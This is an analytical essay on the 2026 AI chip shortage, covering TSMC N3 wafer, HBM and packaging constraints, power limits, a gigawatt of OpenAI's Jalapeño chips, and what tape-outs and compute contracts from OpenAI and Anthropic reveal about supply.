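That changed in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and Rubin uses N3. Google's TPUs moved to N3 with Ironwood, and Amazon's chips did so with Trainium3. AMD already used N3 and is keeping it for part of its next chip. According to Chiam and colleagues, the chips that work alongside accelerators are also moving to N3, including Nvidia's Vera server processor, its new NVLink switch and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6.

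Chip designers were moving from TSMC's 5-nanometre family to N3, which had less capacity. By Epoch's estimates, TSMC made about 576,000 wafers on the 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025 and 400,000 on N3, and phone and PC makers had already claimed most of the N3 wafers.

SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Part of the jump from Epoch's 10% is due to a difference in scope. SemiAnalysis includes server processors and network chips, while Epoch counts only accelerators and measures them against the 3- and 5-nanometre families together. But the number of wafers is also growing substantially. SemiAnalysis expects smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Those come out of the roughly 40% that AI leaves, so AI must be getting more than 600,000. Epoch's four designers used fewer than 400,000 across both families in 2025.

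The 86% forecast is less certain, and it doesn't mean that AI companies will have outbid phone makers for all of those wafers, because many phone chips were due to move to TSMC's 2-nanometre process anyway. Chiam and colleagues do think the shortage is speeding up the move.

Phones are also the most likely source of extra N3 wafers in the short run, because higher memory prices make phones more expensive and people buy fewer of them. SemiAnalysis calculates that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

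### Why TSMC can't quickly make more

TSMC lacks cleanroom space, the factory floor with filtered air where the machines stand. It has to build more before it can install more equipment. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC couldn't meet demand for the next two years.

The shortage goes back to investment decisions TSMC made several years ago. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, while cloud companies were increasing theirs after the release of ChatGPT. TSMC's spending then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so spending in 2026 would add almost no capacity that year, a little in 2027 and most of it in 2028 and 2029.

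Stratechery argues that TSMC's cautious investment was rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are factories and machines, which it must pay for whether or not orders arrive. Investing cautiously protected TSMC from a collapse in demand, but its customers lost the sales that more chips would have brought them.

TSMC has since sped up. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it raised its planned spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and said it was adding three N3 factories. By October there was a fourth. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives the dates for mass production:

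- the first new factory in Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027
- the second new factory in Tainan: first half of 2028
- Japan: 2028

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, so four new factories for N3, which began earning revenue in 2023, are unusual. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to N3 and moving some work between factories. SemiAnalysis expected these measures to push N3 output above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

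TSMC seems to be making more N3 wafers. N3 brought in 25% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when total revenue was $35.9 billion, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That share rose to 30% in the second quarter and 33% in the third, while total revenue rose to $40.2 billion and then $46.7 billion. Wafers accounted for about 85% of total revenue in late 2025. If that share hasn't changed, Epoch's method gives roughly 380,000 N3 wafers in the first quarter, 510,000 in the second and 650,000 in the third.

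The last figure is probably too high, because TSMC has been raising its prices. But even if the average N3 wafer cost 20% more than Epoch assumed, TSMC would have made about 540,000 of them in the third quarter, over a third more than at the end of 2025. N3 supply is growing quickly, but there is a shortage because demand is growing faster.

### Does TSMC expect the shortage to end?

Wei sounded more worried in public over the summer. In June he called supply "a little bit tight" and said TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he said the gap between demand and supply was "so big". TSMC also said that month that it foresaw no obstacles to its expansion, but by October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

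*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), covering the same October call, reports Wei as saying that customers keep raising their orders and that it is impossible to judge whether the gap between supply and demand will widen or narrow. Presumably the first statement is a forecast for 2027 and the second a more general caution. In late November, DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still falling short of demand.

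Customers have a reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage, since asking for more may get them a larger share. In July Wei told analysts that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC makes its own lower estimate. TSMC says demand exceeds supply even on that estimate, which allows for its customers' finances and access to electricity. The company has an interest in sounding confident, particularly in an autumn when investors were selling chip shares, but it is spending over $60 billion a year on the assumption that the demand is real.

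### Memory

HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Memory makers have too little cleanroom space to add HBM without making less of other memory, so each gigabyte of HBM that goes into an accelerator leaves three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for the rest of the market.

Accelerators keep needing more memory. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Nvidia has also asked for HBM4 that runs at about 11 gigabits per second per pin. In March, memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with good yields, and Micron was struggling more than SK Hynix or Samsung. Chips that miss the target don't add to the supply Nvidia wants.

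HBM used to be far more profitable than ordinary memory, which gave suppliers a good reason to switch to making it. The shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that HBM has lost this advantage, at least for 2026. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI companies would have to pay more than their contract prices to get additional HBM, and expect the negotiations for 2027 to reflect this.

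Weak sales of phones and PCs will free a little memory for accelerators. SemiAnalysis expects consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%. A 10% fall would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM, and memory makers have probably already planned for it.

### Packaging

The sources disagree most about packaging. In March Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing", which fits the fall from 99% to 84% in Epoch's figures for 2025. In July Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing technology from Intel, saying it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

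Wei's statement is later and comes from the company that does the packaging, so "easing" was probably too optimistic by the summer. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that CoWoS has been short since 2023 and that the shortage has spread to substrates (the small boards under each package) and the special glass cloth inside them. TrendForce expects the shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027. TSMC plans to increase CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by then.

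Packaging is unlikely to have much spare capacity for long because, according to SemiAnalysis, TSMC plans CoWoS capacity with its N3 wafer supply in mind. A packaging line with no dies to package would waste money. As N3 output grows faster than planned, packaging falls behind again.

### A gigawatt of Jalapeños

How much of all this would a gigawatt of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips need? The racks draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, according to Shan and colleagues. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in conversion, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable figure for the whole site:

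1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714,000 chips

The number of dies on a wafer depends on the wafer's diameter d and the die's area A. A common approximation subtracts the partial dies around the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 840 square millimetres, this gives 61 dies per wafer. If careful placement fits 64 and 75% are usable, each wafer yields 48 chips. OpenAI would then need about 15,000 N3 wafers for its compute dies. TSMC made an estimated 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so OpenAI would need less than 4% of a quarter's output, or about three and a half days of production.

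At 216 GiB per chip, the gigawatt of chips needs 154 million GiB of HBM4. Each package holds six stacks, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026), which brings the total to 4.3 million stacks. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that world HBM demand in 2026 is around 35 billion gigabits. The gigawatt would take 3.5% of that, or 14% of an average quarter's demand. Memory makers could instead use the same wafer area to make enough memory for 29 to 39 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

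The packaging estimate is rougher. Epoch allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack. With the compute die, an I/O die guessed at 200 square millimetres, and some room between the parts, the interposer comes to about 2,000 square millimetres. About 20 interposers fit on a wafer, so if 97% of the packages work, OpenAI needs about 37,000 CoWoS wafers. That is nearly a fifth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025, or about an eighth of the quarterly capacity analysts expect at the end of 2026.

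| Assumptions | Chips | N3 wafers for compute dies | CoWoS wafers | HBM, million GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 1.4 kW, 75% usable | 714,000 | 15,000 | 37,000 | 154 |
| 1.25 kW (racks only, no cooling) | 800,000 | 17,000 | 41,000 | 173 |
| 1.7 kW (full rated host power plus 20% for cooling) | 588,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 127 |
| 50% of dies usable | 714,000 | 22,000 | 37,000 | 154 |
| 85% of dies usable | 714,000 | 13,000 | 37,000 | 154 |

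The yield is more likely to be near the top of the range than the bottom, because Jalapeño has spare cores and memory channels that let OpenAI use many faulty dies. None of these variations raises the wafer count above 6% of a quarter's output.

This makes N3 look like OpenAI's smallest problem, which is odd if N3 is one of the industry's biggest constraints. SemiAnalysis' own numbers suggest that the simple count is too low. In its phone example, about 109,000 wafers make 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million Ironwood TPUs, each with two compute dies. A gigawatt of Jalapeños would need about 56,000 wafers at Rubin's ratio of wafers to compute dies, or 26,000 at Ironwood's.

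SemiAnalysis doesn't explain its ratios. They may assume lower yields and include the other N3 silicon that a working system needs, such as Jalapeño's I/O die and the ten or so Tomahawk 6 switch chips in each rack. But that extra silicon would probably add only a few thousand wafers to the 15,000, so it doesn't account for the whole gap.

Phones and PCs also use N3, so comparing the gigawatt with AI's share of the wafers is fairer. If AI gets 60% of a quarter's 400,000 wafers, the gigawatt takes 6% of AI's wafers on the simple count and 11–23% at SemiAnalysis' ratios. The higher range is close to the shares for packaging (12–19%) and HBM (14%). The shortages of wafers, packaging and HBM therefore look about equally severe, which would make sense if TSMC and its customers plan the components together, so 10% more of only one component wouldn't produce 10% more accelerators.

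### Silicon or power?

Finished accelerators also need electricity, and the sources seem to disagree about whether power or chip supply is the bottleneck. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC considered the power supply when planning its factories. Wei answered that cloud companies had been working on power for five or six years, and that their message was "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". In August Shan and colleagues wrote that data-centre power, rather than money or floor space, was limiting OpenAI. Nvidia told the Hot Chips conference the same month that data centres were "power limited". In November the International Energy Agency blamed both delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment.

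The number of accelerators that can actually run is

min(chips delivered, power available ÷ power per chip)

With a gigawatt of power, OpenAI would leave 300 megawatts unused if it had 500,000 Jalapeños, and would have 286,000 chips in storage if it had a million. Some companies can be short of chips while others are short of power, and the same can be true of different buildings in one company, because nobody can quickly move a grid connection from a site with too few chips to one with too many. OpenAI could therefore be short of power even during a worldwide chip shortage.

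Wei was repeating what large cloud companies had told him. These companies own data centres and have spent years planning their electricity supply. They also want TSMC to build more factories, which gave them a reason to tell it that silicon was the problem. OpenAI's computing needs have grown much faster than those of an established cloud company, and it depends heavily on data centres that others build, so power would plausibly limit it first.

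In a weaker sense, any finished data centre is "power limited" because its electrical capacity is fixed, so its owner earns more by getting more work out of each watt, even while waiting for chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress this limit, because it favours efficient new GPUs over cheaper ones. Shan and colleagues make the stronger claim about OpenAI, but give no figures for its power or its stock of chips.

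Chiam and colleagues report that even Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, almost two generations old, were getting more expensive to rent in March. A shortage of chips would cause that, but so would a shortage of data centers with power to run them, so rising rental prices don't show which one is limiting supply.

Inventories are better evidence, because finished accelerators would be piling up if power were the main limit across the industry. TSMC is worried enough about this to check the buildings, racks and electricity at its customers' sites, and by October it was sending its own teams to the United States to do so. It says the results are good, but by June builders had reportedly started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). The largest known stockpile, about 700,000 Nvidia H200s at the end of 2025, resulted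 mostly from export rules.

Across the industry, the supply of wafers, memory and packaging was probably a tighter limit than power in 2026. TSMC still had more orders than it could fill after allowing for power, and there is no sign of a large surplus of chips waiting for electricity. Power was the tighter limit for some companies, probably including OpenAI, and at many sites. The balance could change in 2028, when most of TSMC's new capacity arrives. Data centres that haven't started looking for a grid connection yet may struggle to get one in time.

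The two shortages also make each other worse. A company that can't get more electricity can still increase its computing power by replacing old accelerators with more efficient ones, which need N3 wafers and HBM4. If it swaps 1.4-kilowatt chips for 1-kilowatt chips that do the same work, each gigawatt can power a million chips instead of 714,000, so the company needs 40% more chips to use the same power supply.

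## What a fast tape-out signals about supply

It is easy to take a quick tape-out as a sign that a lab will soon have many more chips. Someone who hears about one might conclude any of four things:

- The lab is good at chip design, or has a partner that is.
- The lab has early access to a foundry's manufacturing process.
- The lab has secured the wafers, HBM and packaging to make the chip in quantity.
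- The world will have more accelerators.

A tape-out is good evidence of design skill and access to a manufacturing process. It is weak evidence that anyone has reserved production capacity, and by itself it is no evidence that total chip supply will grow.

### Skill and access

A layout has to pass every sign-off check before tape-out, so somebody competent must have worked on it, but outsiders often can't tell who. Jalapeño's schedule owed a lot to Broadcom, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes the company's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying in September that it has "consistently" delivered the fastest time to market for Google's TPUs. With that kind of help, a lab with an average chip team might also tape out quickly. A fast tape-out can also mean that the design was simple, as with Google's first TPU, or that the team cut verification short, which only becomes apparent when the chips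 come back from the fab.

Engineers can't lay out a chip without the foundry's confidential design rules and a library of cells for its process, so a tape-out on N3P also proves that OpenAI or Broadcom had access to both. That access wasn't especially early in Jalapeño's case, because TSMC has been earning revenue from its N3 family since 2023. A tape-out on a process that hasn't reached mass production would be stronger evidence of early access. Neither kind of tape-out shows how many wafers a customer will get, because a foundry can give the same files to dozens of customers but has to divide a limited number of wafers among them.

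### A tape-out needs very few wafers

Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25. If each wafer yields 48 usable Jalapeños, as estimated earlier, one lot makes 1,200 chips, which would draw less than 2 megawatts in a data centre. A gigawatt of these chips would take about 600 lots. OpenAI could have taped out the chip, tested it and published benchmarks with one lot, without reserving foundry capacity for the other 599.

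A tape-out is weak evidence that a company has reserved supply. A company that spends half a billion dollars on a design presumably expects to get it made, and planners now talk to suppliers before a design exists. But this is equally true of a chip that took three years, so a fast tape-out is no stronger evidence than a slow one. A chip that is ready earlier than its maker planned may just wait longer for its wafers.

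Anthropic's case shows that a lab can arrange a large supply of chips without designing its own. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom said in a securities filing that Anthropic will access about 3.5 gigawatts of this through Broadcom. This is in addition to 1 gigawatt due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Four days after the announcement, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still only exploring a chip of its own and had no specific design or dedicated team.

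By September the plan had grown. CRN reports that Broadcom expects to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic in 2027, compared with 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño chips to OpenAI. Anthropic, which has no chip of its own, is therefore due to receive nearly four times as much capacity from Broadcom as OpenAI, whose chip taped out in nine months.

### Binding orders and announced intentions

Contracts are much better evidence of supply than tape-outs, but some are much more binding than others. Considering what each side would lose by backing out helps show how binding a contract is.

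The agreement that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 is near the weak end. Morningstar's *Broadcom* describes it as an agreement to collaborate on 10 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2029. Jalapeño hadn't taped out at the time. If all 10 gigawatts were Jalapeños, OpenAI would need between 150,000 and 560,000 N3 wafers, depending on which of the earlier estimates is right. TSMC made only about 1.2 million N3 wafers for all its customers in 2025. Tan now expects more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor, so much of the 10 gigawatts is still only an intention.

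Broadcom's own supply is more certain. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan telling investors that the company had "secured the supply" to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in 2027. He used a looser phrase, "line of sight", for the $230 billion he forecasts for 2028, though CRN reports that Broadcom has the supply for that year too.

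Tan spoke of $350 billion of chips over two years and linked them to 30 gigawatts, which works out to about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would be worth about $15 billion, or an eighth of Broadcom's AI revenue for 2027, and Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would be worth about half of that revenue. This estimate is crude because a gigawatt of TPUs and a gigawatt of Jalapeños probably cost different amounts.

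Even a secure allocation through Broadcom doesn't cover Jalapeño's memory, which Broadcom doesn't supply. Tan said the memory shortage can delay customers in deploying Broadcom's products. Memory is also the largest gap in the public evidence on OpenAI's supply. TrendForce has reported that Samsung supplies Jalapeño's HBM4, but there seems to be no public contract that gives a quantity, a price or an end date.

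Broadcom's April filing describes a signed agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts is conditional, so the agreement is closer to a reservation than an order. The same filing discloses a "Supply Assurance Agreement" with Google, running up to 2031, for networking and other rack components. Google competes with both labs for the same factories, and it has secured part of its supply for longer than either of them seems to have.

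The firmest evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the commitments at $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and another $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic can cancel some of these obligations but must pay others whether or not it uses the capacity (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). An amended version of the prospectus sets minimum payments that Anthropic owes even for capacity it leaves idle: Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

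Such a "take-or-pay" commitment binds the buyer more tightly than the seller. Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so a late supplier loses revenue while Anthropic goes without compute. Anthropic also warns investors that these three companies compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic's contract with a cloud company doesn't oblige TSMC to make the chips, so the cloud company or its design partner needs its own agreement with TSMC. Someone also has to buy the memory.

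The size of Anthropic's commitments is also a weakness. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take nearly 19 years to spend the $417 billion it has committed. If its revenue stopped growing, its suppliers would probably have to renegotiate.

In a shortage, a customer can also prepay, which gives the supplier money to expand and the customer a better claim on the output. Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom does almost the opposite, because it lets Anthropic delay payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of the quarterly fees Anthropic owes for leasing its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five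 years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

A supplier that finances its own customer presumably intends to deliver. The contract took effect on 31 March, a week before the public announcement, so money was already committed when the deal was announced. Outside lenders are also involved. Broadcom's finance chief said that the first $35 billion of a financing programme with Apollo and Blackstone closed in June, for the gigawatt that Anthropic is already deploying. But Anthropic blacked out the price of each pod of chips in the published contracts, so outsiders can't reliably estimate how many accelerators the money will buy.

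| Evidence | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 (Morningstar) | 10 gigawatts, 2026–2029 | Agreement to collaborate; the chip hadn't taped out |
| Broadcom's filing on Anthropic, April 2026 (Broadcom) | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Signed, but Anthropic's use is conditional |
| Broadcom's supply for 2027 (Constellation Research) | About $115 billion of AI revenue | Supply secured, according to Tan; excludes memory |
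| Anthropic's cloud minimums (Sean) | At least $276.2 billion | Owed regardless of use, paid as capacity arrives |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic (Rijo) | Up to $42 billion | Signed contract that finances chip leases |

### Why a new design doesn't add to world supply

Suppose that chip designers share W wafers a year, and that design number i needs wᵢ wafers for each working accelerator. The numbers of accelerators, n₁, n₂ and so on, then have to satisfy

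n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + … ≤ W

with similar limits for HBM and packaging. A new chip adds one more term on the left and leaves W unchanged. If the other designers were already using all the wafers, one of them has to give some up.

This can happen inside a single supplier. Broadcom handles chips for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic gets its TPUs through Broadcom too. Tan says demand exceeds what the company can promise for 2027, so a wafer used for Jalapeños may leave one fewer for TPUs. Broadcom can try to get more wafers from TSMC, but then another TSMC customer probably gets fewer.

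Tan also told analysts, "We can ship significantly more", which seems to contradict this. He was explaining that the forecast was cautious because customers might not have data centres ready for the chips. Both limits could be real at different sites and in different quarters, but a new chip design wouldn't fix a shortage of data centres either.

A custom chip can make one shortage worse while easing another. Jalapeño has six stacks of HBM for its single compute die, while Rubin has eight for two, so Jalapeño needs 50% more stacks per compute die. HBM was probably the scarcest component in late 2025.

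### What a custom chip can still change

A lab can still gain from its own chip when world output is fixed, for instance by getting more work out of the same resources. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* gives the example of an off-the-shelf accelerator with slightly more memory than a model needs. A lab that designs the chip and the model together can leave out the extra memory, freeing it for other chips.

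The gain depends on what the lab is short of, since a chip that does more work per watt doesn't necessarily do more per wafer:

work per wafer = work per watt × watts per die × usable dies per wafer

Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and one Rubin compute die at 900 to 1,150. If the two chips had the same yield and did the same work per rated watt, a wafer of Rubin dies would do 1.3 to 1.6 times as much work as a wafer of Jalapeño dies. To match Rubin per wafer, Jalapeño would have to do that much more work per rated watt. SemiAnalysis did find Jalapeño ahead of Rubin per megawatt, but it counted electricity for the whole data centre, so its result doesn't show whether Jalapeño has a large enough lead per rated watt. Jalapeño looks more useful to a lab that is short of power than to one that is short of wafers.

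Another attraction of custom chips is lower supplier margins. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make. A GPU company with a 75% gross margin would charge $40,000, and a design partner with a 50% margin would charge $20,000. (All these figures are invented.) But the lab also has to recover the cost of designing the chip and its software. If that cost is $1 billion, it adds $1,400 per chip when spread over the 714,000 chips in a gigawatt. Spread over only 50,000 chips, it adds $20,000, which cancels the saving. A lab saves money only if it makes many chips, and that takes many wafers, so a custom chip isn't a way around the wafer shortage.

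Broadcom seems to accept lower margins on this business. CRN reports that sales of custom accelerators grew relative to more profitable products, which lowered Broadcom's overall margin, and that Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin". But in a shortage the labs may not keep all of the saving. If several of them use it to bid for the same wafers and memory, some of it goes to TSMC and the memory makers.

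A custom chip can also give a lab bargaining power. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, calls Jalapeño "a credible first-party path" alongside other companies' accelerators. She writes that a credible choice of suppliers lets OpenAI send its demand wherever it gets the most performance per dollar and "maintain pricing discipline". This is plausible given the sums involved. A 1% discount on $100 billion of compute is worth $1 billion, about the full cost of developing a chip and its software, so a custom chip could pay for itself even if the lab made very few of them.

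A quick tape-out matters most in negotiations with suppliers. Working silicon is harder for a supplier to ignore than a rumour that a customer may design a chip someday, and a lab that can produce a new design in a year could have an alternative before its next contract. The threat is weaker when the supplier is sold out. If Nvidia can sell every GPU to somebody else, it has little reason to cut the price for OpenAI. I expect most of the bargaining value to appear once the shortage eases, and only in new contracts, since a lab can't easily reopen the ones it has signed.

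### Anthropic's chip and a second foundry

Anthropic moved from exploring a chip to hiring for one within about four months. In early July, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that early-stage work had begun and that Anthropic had talked to Samsung about making the chip. Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026) added that the company hadn't committed to a design.

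Less than two weeks later, Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relayed a report that Samsung had won the contract to make the chip on its 2-nanometre process. Neither company seems to have confirmed it. A firm production order would be odd for a chip with no settled design, so "talks" is the safer description.

In August Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* describes a job listing that offered $320,000 to $485,000 for engineers who had "shipped silicon". Anthropic said that it would design the hardware and its models together but that chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central.

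The most recent news is from November, when The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reported that Anthropic was testing how much its own models help it design chips. 金融界's *Anthropic IPO前展示借助Claude加速芯片研发能力，称可缩短定制芯片研发时间* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, puts the hardware team at 15 people and adds that Anthropic has approached chip-design software companies for data to train Claude on. Fifteen people could plan an architecture, but they would struggle to verify and lay out a large accelerator by themselves, even with very good AI tools, so Anthropic will almost certainly need a design partner.

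As of early December, Anthropic seems to have published no schedule, and it hasn't named a foundry or a partner. OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño is a rough guide. It runs 29 months from the first hiring to the planned first deployment and 41 months to most of the volume. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and kept the same pace, its first chips would enter service around January 2029 and most of the volume would arrive around January 2030. If Claude halved the nine months that OpenAI took from RTL to tape-out, those dates would be four or five months earlier. Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic in 2027 and possibly another 10 in 2028. Anthropic's supply for the next two years therefore depends almost entirely on its contracts rather than its chip team.

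The Samsung talks are still interesting because using a second foundry is one way a custom chip could add to world supply. According to Stratechery, most designers stay with TSMC anyway because getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, the process may turn out worse, and Samsung and Intel are less used to serving outside customers. If a switch failed, Nvidia could lose a generation of products for the sake of a small saving on each chip.

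A lab risks less because it doesn't sell its chip to anyone and can keep using the accelerators it already buys if the chip fails. It also may not need the best process. *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* (Liu, 2026) argues that Anthropic's chip would aim for cheaper inference rather than top performance. Samsung has reasons to want the business too. Zafar's sources expected the order to help reverse the foundry's deficit, and a foundry that is losing money probably has room for another customer. Samsung also makes HBM, so Anthropic might be able to negotiate for logic wafers and memory together, although that HBM would otherwise have gone to someone else's accelerators.

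金融界 notes that a custom chip could cause friction between Anthropic and two of its current suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among the investors that have put about $90 billion into Anthropic. I doubt the friction will be serious while both suppliers can sell everything they make.

### Does faster design raise supply over time?

Faster design arguably does raise supply, though not immediately. A lab that needs two years to adapt a chip to another process can't use capacity that is free now, but one that needs nine months can move to whichever foundry has room, or redesign the chip around memory that is easier to get. For instance, chips for prefill need less memory bandwidth than chips for decode, so some might work without HBM.

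I think this is right, but the effect is limited. Suppose a second foundry has 10,000 idle wafers a month, and faster design lets a lab start using them nine months sooner. The world gains

10,000 × 9 = 90,000 wafers

At Jalapeño's simple count of 15,000 wafers per gigawatt, 90,000 wafers would make 6 gigawatts of chips. That gain is large, but it happens only once, because after those nine months the slower designer would have been using the same wafers. The chips also need memory, and 6 gigawatts of Jalapeños would take about 28% of the HBM that the world makes in nine months. Most of that HBM already has buyers. Without extra memory or a different memory design, many of the wafers would become processors that nobody could finish.

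A chip's logic, written as RTL, carries over fairly well to a new foundry, but engineers have to redo the physical layout with that foundry's cells and get versions of the licensed blocks that work on its process. The lab then has to repeat every step after tape-out, and AI tools do little to shorten those steps. This is partly why "years" is still a fair estimate for a first chip at an unfamiliar foundry.

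If every designer could switch foundries within months, they would soon fill any idle capacity. More supply would then require new factories, which take two to three years to build however quickly the chips are designed.

Faster design could still affect how many factories get built. Stratechery argues that TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing business to a competitor, and that its extra investment would then add to the competitor's. Labs that can quickly move a design to another manufacturer make that loss more likely. This seems to me the strongest argument for a lasting effect on supply, but it requires customers to place large orders with Samsung or Intel. If TSMC responded by approving a factory in early 2027, production there would start in 2029 or 2030.

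## How far compute limits frontier AI progress

A lab that gets more accelerators can use them for final training runs, for research experiments or for serving users. Final training runs take up a fairly small part of a lab's compute, so a chip shortage probably hurts a frontier lab mostly by limiting its experiments and its sales. How long a shortage delays better models depends on whether researchers, human or AI, can make the same progress with fewer experiments, and the evidence on that is poor.

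### Where the compute goes

A final training run produces a model that the lab releases. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Before the final run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data (text that models write for training other models) and train models that the lab never releases. This work and the final runs make up the lab's research and development (R&D) compute. The lab uses the rest of its compute to serve users.

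Final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute bills when they went public. To estimate the cost of each run, they used

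cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that the run achieves. MiniMax's share was the highest, at 22.6%, but a single video model may account for about 40% of its training costs. Without that model family, the share drops to about 12%. All these figures measure money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

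Compute is split more evenly between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between them in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI counts as R&D compute the $4.1 billion that The Information reported the company spent on training in 2025. A gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies another $2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of this went to serving customers and most went to R&D.

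| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion, a larger share than in 2025 | | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | | 22.6% |
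| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | | 12.3% |

If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its compute.

Labs have started to publish a little about their internal R&D. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things the public should be able to track, including compute allocation. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety work and about 12% for AI-driven R&D, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, and the categories could overlap.

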